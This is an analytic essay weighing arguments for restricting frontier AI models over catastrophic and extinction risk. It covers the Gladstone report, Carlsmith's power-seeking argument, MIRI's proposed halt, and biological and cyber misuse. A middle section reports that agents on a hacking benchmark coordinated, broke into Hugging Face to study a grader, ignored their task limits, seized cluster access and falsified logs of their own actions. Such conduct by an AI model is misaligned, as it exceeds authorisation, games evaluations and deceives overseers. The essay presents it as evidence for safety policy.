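# Catastrophic and extinction risks from advanced AI as grounds for restricting the spread of powerful models

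## The argument and its terms

Some governments, researchers and AI companies believe that states should limit who can obtain the most capable AI models, because these models could help cause a catastrophe and, in the worst case, human extinction. This policy is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. It aims to prevent, or at least delay, the spread of dangerous capabilities. Governments have already imposed some limits, including a June 2026 United States order against two models made by Anthropic.

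Some opponents of restriction want capable models published for anyone to use. Others think that nobody should build the most dangerous models at all, and that limiting who has them would not solve the problem. The argument for restriction (the restriction argument) has five premises, and much of the disagreement is over which of them to accept. The argument uses a few terms that need defining first.

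### Weights, and how a capability spreads

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes huge clusters of specialised chips and a budget that few organisations have. Running the finished model takes far less, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power has the capability, whether or not they paid for the training.

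A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers, which makes the model closed. Customers then send requests over the internet and get answers back, an arrangement known as hosted access. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious accounts, cut off a customer or switch the service off. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone download, run and modify it. People often loosely call such models "open source". Meta's Llama 3, for instance, came with its weights but without all of its code or its training data, as Bengüsü Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out in the centre's *AI governance challenges part 3*.

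Özcan uses "proliferation" for the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through free access, leaks or theft. A broader sense, covering every way a capability can reach more holders, is more useful here because states have tried to block several of those ways. Publication is the simplest, followed by leaks and theft. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week, Özcan notes, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Hosted access also spreads a capability, but the provider keeps some control over its use.

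Distillation, which is less obvious, means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities without anyone needing access to the original weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca for under $600 by training LLaMA further on text produced by an OpenAI model. They took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the recipe stayed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Finally, a newcomer with enough chips and enough skilled people can train a comparable model from scratch.

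Governments can use an old tool against some of these routes, the export control, which requires a licence before an item goes abroad. Export controls can also cover what lawyers call a deemed export, the release of a controlled item or piece of knowledge to a foreign person inside the country.

Unlike hosted access, publication cannot be undone, and much of the argument depends on this difference. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a large language model (LLM), and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies soon spread across the internet. Nothing suggests that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but the same few hours would have been enough for a dangerous model to spread. People can store copies offline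 on any number of machines, and tracing them all is close to impossible.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone with the weights can remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) for a harmful purpose, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, or reversing the earlier training that taught the model to refuse. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, and the worry is about the few who have both. They can also study an open-weight model to find weak points in similar closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its research aims tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, since prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

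*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and warns against reading the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. The warning is half right, because years of open releases without a disaster are some evidence about the safety of the released models but very little about stronger ones. A weak model also remains weak however long it stays online, so irreversibility makes a mistaken release more serious but doesn't show that a given release would be a mistake.

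### What could go wrong

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, for example because systems far more capable than people take over the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that leaves a continent without electricity through a winter and might kill many thousands of people. Writers on the subject often switch between the two terms, which matters because the probability of one is no guide to the probability of the other.

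The remaining terms describe how the harm comes about. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do damage, as when a terrorist group has a model guide it through making a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers before its operators can shut it down, and then keep pursuing its own ends. Destabilisation means that AI, or the race for it, makes war or coercion between states more likely. A government might, for instance, bomb a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival is months from an unbeatable advantage.

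Each cause suggests a different remedy. If terrorists are the danger, it may be enough to keep the model weights from them while a few careful companies continue their work. That would not stop a system from escaping one of those companies, because loss of control can begin at the developer, before anyone else has a copy of the model. Denying a model to a rival state might ease tensions between great powers or worsen them.

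### The Gladstone report

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), written for the US State Department and published on 11 March 2024, was one of the first full statements of the restriction argument. Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall is a former Defense Department official. Their four-person company, Gladstone AI, earned its money by briefing government employees on AI.

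The report's origins help explain why it treats AI as something like a weapon of mass destruction. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers had briefed officials since 2021 and were repeatedly told that the risks were real but were another department's responsibility. In late 2021 they found interest at the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the part of the State Department that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and later described the report as the "first-ever assessment of proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI", as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*.

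The work took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud companies, security specialists, and staff at the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team had also sought out sceptics and asked government experts on weapons of mass destruction to challenge its analysis and recommendations.

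Harris and colleagues focused on two dangers. The first is weaponisation, a form of misuse that includes biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quotes their example of a user who crashes the North American electric grid by typing a single command. The second is loss of control. They argued that a highly capable system pursuing almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on and gaining influence over its surroundings, so a system whose goals differ from its makers' would have reason to resist them. In their account, competition makes both dangers worse because a company racing to be first has little immediate incentive to spend on safety or on protecting its weights from theft. They wrote that proliferation also "serves to amplify both risks".

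They wrote that advanced AI could destabilise global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". They feared an arms race in which countries hurry to build their own systems, which could lead to fatal accidents and war between states, among other results. A footnote defines "catastrophic risks" as everything up to and including human extinction, so the case for the plan rests on that whole range of harm.

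Under their proposals, the government would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. It would then build up its own expertise and fund safety research, create a regulatory agency with licensing powers, and finally write the system into international law. According to TIME, the proposals called for Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers below that limit but near the frontier would need permission to train and deploy models. The proposals also called for the authorities to "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison terms for violators, and for tighter controls on making and exporting AI chips.

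To set such limits, Harris and colleagues borrowed an idea from nuclear arms control, the breakout timeline: how long an actor would need to train, from nothing, a system equal to the best in existence. Their worked example aims to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, gives the tiers of the example, counted in the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training:

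- From $10^{23}$ operations, a developer would have to test the model, and a good enough score on a standard exam of general knowledge would move it up a tier.
- From $10^{24}$, the developer would have to guard the weights, because a leak would be irreversible and could harm national security.
- From $10^{25}$, nobody could train the model at all for the time being, because of the risk of losing control.

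These tiers match dangers to restrictions more carefully than most of the rhetoric around the report. Fear of what others might do with a model supports guarding its weights, while fear of the model itself supports not building it. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the question was how to introduce safeguards, not how to stop AI development, yet the top tier would stop development above a ceiling. The example ceiling was also low. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-4, which was already on sale at the time and has long since been surpassed, whereas TIME had described the ceiling as just above GPT-4's level. Someone from Gladstone's side replied under his essay that the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but added that people would treat such numbers as a proposal anyway.

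Edouard Harris conceded that a ban on publishing weights was hard to recommend. He told VentureBeat that experimenting with open models has real benefits for safety, but that the balance shifts as models grow stronger, because someone else may fine-tune a model that looked safe "and if that happens you can't take it back". He also said that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous a person could make an open model. A supporter of the ban can treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution, while an opponent will ask how a government could decide which models to ban.

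### Did it overstate the case?

Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, objected that the report's whole argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to outperform people across the board, which did not exist and which many experts doubted ever would. According to the report itself, there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. In early 2024, the argument about loss of control therefore rested on theory and on experiments with much weaker systems. The objection applies less to the argument about misuse, which doesn't require AGI, only a model capable enough to help someone cause harm.

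The report's most quotable number is also its weakest. Gladstone asked people at frontier developers for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan repeated the report's caution that the estimates were informal and probably biased. Jeremie or Edouard Harris (Krietzberg gives only the surname) later put the number of respondents at "5-10". The question was also vague, and Mowshowitz wondered whether an AI effort that swung an election would count. The year passed without the sort of catastrophe the report was concerned with. That does not refute the estimates, since even with a 20% risk a year would usually pass without one, but a handful of guesses is weak evidence of the true risk.

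Mowshowitz is the more interesting critic because he already agreed with the conclusion. He thought the report described the developers broadly accurately but would not persuade an informed sceptic. Its testimony consisted of a few alarming anecdotes from about two hundred conversations, and a doubter could assume that these came from the most worried people in the sample. He wanted to know what share of those asked thought their own employer was unprepared. He also objected that the report did not answer what he considered the best opposing arguments, that governments regulate badly and that large companies tend to capture the rules meant to bind them.

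The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* suggested that the report also served to promote a political action committee. Beall had left Gladstone and launched such a committee, to campaign for AI safety laws, on the day of publication. That is a fair reason to read the report's prose warily, but it does not weaken the arguments. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, saw "a lot of hype" in the report, along with real threats and some sensible policy.

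The State Department commissioned the report but did not adopt it as policy, so headlines about a "government-commissioned" warning overstated its standing. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors alone are responsible for the contents, and their views are not those of the department or the government. An official repeated the point to Egan. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to its list. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, recommended a slower approach to open weights, in which the government would first collect evidence, then compare it with set thresholds, and impose restrictions only if the risks proved large enough.

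### The five premises

Stripped of its particular numbers, the reasoning in the Gladstone report goes like this:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. The chance of that is high enough to warrant action by the state.
3. Wider possession of the most capable models raises the chance.
4. Governments can slow the spread for long enough to matter.
5. Slowing it is worth the costs, and better than the alternatives.

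If all five premises hold, governments should limit the spread of powerful models. The first premise is only that something could happen, so a person may accept it and reject any of the others. Bader granted that there were real concerns but thought there was time to consider them, and he doubted that laws could reverse the spread of the technology. His objection is to the fourth premise. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, partly shares that objection. He sympathised with the worry about open models but asked TIME whether an American ban would just send their developers to Europe. Mowshowitz agreed that a ceiling was needed but argued over how high it should be. That is a dispute about the downsides of restriction, which fall under the fifth premise.

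The third premise is easy to pass over because it looks like common sense for misuse, where the more people have a weapon, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. It is less obvious for loss of control. Harris and colleagues argued there mainly from competition, saying that if more countries have chips and models, more of them will race, and racing leads to accidents. Someone who thinks the leading developers are already racing hard enough to lose control on their own can accept the first two premises, reject the third for this danger, and conclude that restrictions should target the building of the models rather than their spread.

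## Extinction through loss of control

Loss of control is the danger in the restriction argument with the most direct link to human extinction. A pandemic started by terrorists or a war between great powers could kill an enormous number of people, but humanity would probably survive either one. An AI system that had escaped human control might keep working against the survivors. Anyone who fears this has to explain why a system would do that, and people can accept or reject each of the several steps in the explanation separately.

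Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote the argument out premise by premise. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and he set a deadline of 2070. By then, the argument goes:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
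2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but look good enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
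6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times \cdots \times P(6\mid 1,\ldots,5)$$

Assigning each premise a probability of 80% gives an overall probability of about 26%. Carlsmith himself estimated roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes a future in which people survive indefinitely at the mercy of machines, so his estimate covers more than extinction.

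In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, go further than Carlsmith, who considers the catastrophe a serious possibility rather than the expected result.

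### Why a system might slip out of control

The argument starts from the observation that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because they are better at planning, learning and working together. People should therefore be wary of building something that is better than they are at all three. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human without schooling or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology explain much of human dominance. He replies that artificial systems can also form groups and build technology, and that they escape many limits of the brain. A computer chip's clock runs about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and a program is easy to copy. Speed and copying don't amount to good judgement,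 but they make it hard to argue that human ability is a natural limit.

A system that could outplan people would be harmless if it wanted what they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would, because developers grow a modern AI model more than they design it. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or write in different ones. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. One objection is that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers choose the training data, test the results and try again. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees, by contrast, did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. In reply, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points to easier problems that developers have tried and failed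 to solve. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

Testing also gets harder if a system can tell when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and lists this awareness as a separate precondition. A system that knew it was in training could behave well during training and differently afterwards.

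A system with the wrong goals need not be dangerous if those goals are modest. The argument therefore relies on the claim, also made in the Gladstone report, that gaining influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power for this reason. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that the proofs do not establish what the argument requires. For instance, a result about most possible goals is little evidence about the particular goals that training produces. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim, limited to strategic agents that do suitable kinds of planning. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems become such agents.

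Finally, people have to fail to correct the problem in time. Many sceptics reject the argument at this step, since engineers normally learn from small accidents before large ones happen. Carlsmith replies that ordinary accidents are a poor comparison, because a capable system with conflicting goals would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas even radioactive waste, which is hard to clean up, does not try to avoid being cleaned up. Scher and colleagues think competition makes correction harder, and the Gladstone report makes the same point, since each company fears that the others will carry on if it stops.

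### The July 2026 intrusion

Until recently, most of the evidence for these steps came from small experiments. But in July 2026, AI agents (models set up to take a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and no human had told them to break in.

The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

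OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

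Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They split up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

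The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden strings when they broke into another company. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated grader would also check whether they had used the permitted weakness, and METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

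The intrusion is strong evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded cheating of this kind, such as probing the test's own infrastructure, and that the cheating had become more frequent during the run. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One stopped because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from being moved.

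The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, which an agent intent on staying switched on would be unlikely to do, and some runs crashed or ended early as a result. The agents also did not come close to outplanning humanity. Together they achieved things that METR doubts a single agent could have managed, but they also got in each other's way and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

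People were slow to correct the agents. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. They had the software store rebuilt, which wiped the board, and agents had set up another by 8 July. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. An alert led to the discovery on 19 July, six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. On the same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials meant to deceive the grader, not human investigators, but the same technique could mislead people.

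OpenAI then shut the runs down and locked away the main model's weights. This was a temporary loss of control in the everyday sense, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances or how the behaviour arose in training. METR's investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

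### Was it just bad containment?

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), academics at the University of Surrey, blame the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, and reject the idea that the models went rogue. They argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the models "did what they had been instructed to do", which was to find complicated routes through computer systems, and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

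They are right about the containment. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that running the models with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product can make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times rarer. These ordinary fixes are evidence against the idea that such systems are already beyond anyone's control.

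The claim about instructions holds up less well. Woodward and Rogoyski relied on OpenAI's first disclosure in July. METR later reported that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one weakness in one program, and that agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways around it. So the agents pursued something they had been told not to pursue, and the people in charge failed to stop them. The loss-of-control argument depends on both failures. It also depends on containment continuing to fail as systems improve, which one incident cannot establish.

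Controlled tests provide a little evidence about the risk of losing control. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes work by Britain's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The higher rate in the newer, more capable model is worrying, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

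In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also noted that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. OpenAI did stop the July agents, which is consistent with the report's main judgement, but the incident showed that a frontier company can miss a large coordinated effort by its own systems for days.

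### Would everyone die?

The last step in the argument is from a system that people cannot control to human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research institute RAND Corporation, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tested this step. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet.

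The researchers found that killing every human would be very hard, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. The world's nuclear arsenals are probably too small to do it, even counting fallout and the cold that would follow. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease or global heating, but an AI system would have to infect communities that had isolated themselves, or arrange the manufacture of enormous quantities of heat-trapping gases.

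RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical equipment, got humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without humans to maintain it. The report does not expect extinction to happen by accident, but it does not rule extinction out.

This is useful because it replaces a vague fear with requirements that people can watch for. The July agents had none of the four in any serious form. But the method can only examine weapons that people already understand. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to bring new kinds of technology, and they think extinction could also be a side effect if systems pursued goals that made no provision for human survival. A reader can fairly object that an unknown weapon is not evidence of anything. Even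 so, the RAND result does not refute most of Carlsmith's argument, because his conclusion requires only permanent disempowerment, and a system could take control of the world's governments and industries without killing everyone.

### Keeping the model at home does not solve it

Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Neither a ban on publishing weights nor export controls would have prevented the intrusion, because nothing had to leave the company for it to happen. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's public release and neglect how its owner runs it.

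In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) apply this to whole strategies by comparing four futures. In the first, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and eventually use that ability. In the second, the United States races ahead through a national project and keeps its models from everybody else. The third continues today's light regulation. In the fourth, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage, much as in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements of how much risk each future carries. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship.

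| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher are from MIRI and favour the halt, so its top rating is unsurprising. The row for the national project is still useful because that project is the purest form of nonproliferation in the table. It does well against terrorism but badly against loss of control, where the risk is rated "high". A reader who trusted the American project to control its systems would lower that rating, but would need a reason other than the project's security.

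*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for stopping or restricting dangerous AI work and finds that most of them need tight security for model weights and limits on open release, since nobody can recall published weights. The danger of losing control is therefore a much stronger reason for nonproliferation as part of a wider ban than for nonproliferation alone.

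### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted an international agreement to put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries would receive security and access to AI computing for permitted uses if they joined, and face sanctions if they refused. Both lead countries are essential because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

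The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above $10^{24}$ operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer would need approval and would train under supervision.
- Below $10^{22}$, there would be no restriction.

The ceiling is a tenth of the one in the Gladstone report's worked example. Some existing models already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for jobs such as driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They also want to stop before anyone has trained one, since afterwards governments would have to police the use of models as well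 as their training.

A limit on training would not last without a limit on research. Better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate,

$$3^{t} = \frac{10^{24}}{10^{22}} = 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 4.2 \text{ years},$$

so in a little over four years a developer could reach the capability of today's forbidden level with a training run too small to need approval. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, along with work that would undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" and argue that this one is unavoidable.

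Verification would rely mainly on monitoring chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Governments would trace existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and put inspectors in data centres. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find secret projects. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a project continued anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt it by other means.

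The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a field of safety research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it.

### Why critics call it unworkable

The first difficulty is political. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign a treaty. They hope that leaders who understood the risk would change their minds, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That shows some public demand, but it falls far short of the political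 support needed for a treaty that would have the United States give up its lead.

The second difficulty is cheating, which is a worse problem for research than for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and sting operations. Scher also cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He admits that groups of chips this small are effectively undetectable. They would also be legal under the agreement, which requires monitoring only for groups larger than sixteen. His partial answer is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a cheat would eventually need a larger and more visible test. He guesses that making the research a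 crime would cut it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors would have to look for copies of those systems as well as for people.

Barnett and colleagues also found that most of the plans they compared depend on tools that do not yet have a working prototype, such as chips that can reliably report their location and what they are being used for.

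Others accept that a pause is needed but think a short one would be enough, because AI systems could soon take over the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that stronger ones might not be safe to trust with it. The July intrusion gives some support to that reply, because agents recognised that their actions were forbidden and went ahead anyway to pass a test.

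A government that tracks chips and watches researchers could also use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the present course worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. How convincing this is depends on how soon one expects such a system. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come.

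## Misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks

A model with no goals of its own could still do great harm if it obeys someone who wants to kill a lot of people. The misuse argument is that a few people do want this, that most of them fail or never try because they lack the skill, and that a capable model can supply it. Researchers have no good way of counting such people, so nearly all the evidence is about skill.

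How much a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but still be hindered by inexperience and the physical work. A group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. An insider at a laboratory can bypass the checks that stop outsiders, which makes safeguards in the model less useful. A state gains proportionally the least because it already employs experts, but its resources could make even a modest improvement matter more. The misuse argument is mostly about the lone attacker and the small group.

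Biological weapons and cyberattacks need separate treatment. A model can carry out a cyberattack as well as advise on it, because the attack happens on computers, but a biological attack requires somebody to do physical work in a laboratory. Defending against a cyberattack can also be faster, since a software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, while people have to test, manufacture and inject a vaccine.

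### Between advice and a working weapon

Someone making a biological weapon generally has to find the right information, choose or design an agent, obtain materials, make the agent, test it, produce enough of it and release it. The attempt fails if any step fails, so the chances of success at each step multiply, as in Carlsmith's argument.

How much a model raises an attacker's chance of success depends on which steps it helps with. Suppose a hypothetical attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of two steps on paper and a 10% chance at each of three steps in the laboratory. The overall chance is 0.025%. A model that made success in the paper steps certain would raise it to 0.1%. A model that raised the chance at each laboratory step to 50% would raise the overall chance to about 3%, or 125 times the starting figure.

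Laboratory steps are hard partly because they require tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice, such as how to tell by eye that cells are unhealthy. Much of the disagreement about biological misuse is over whether a chatbot can pass this knowledge on.

Early evidence that chatbots could help people make biological weapons was thin. Chan and colleagues recount that the worry took hold after a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour and suggested ways to get them. Controlled tests were less alarming. In an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. Both tests used older models and judged written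 answers or plans.

Commercial firms that make DNA to order are a natural place to check for misuse, because they turn digital designs into physical molecules. Their screening systems have often relied on comparing each order with known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues warn that AI design tools can produce sequences that do the same job as these but look different enough to pass screening. Small machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench also weaken the check, since their owners don't need to place an order.

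Many of those design tools are specialised programs, much smaller in scope than a frontier model, so restrictions that apply only to frontier models would not cover them. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also gives incomplete protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to analyse them. Still, nobody has published a demonstration in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and laboratory tests confirmed that it worked.

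### What happened when novices tried

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that developers use to detect and block dangerous requests.

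The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together stand in for reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The graders did not know which participants had used a model.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

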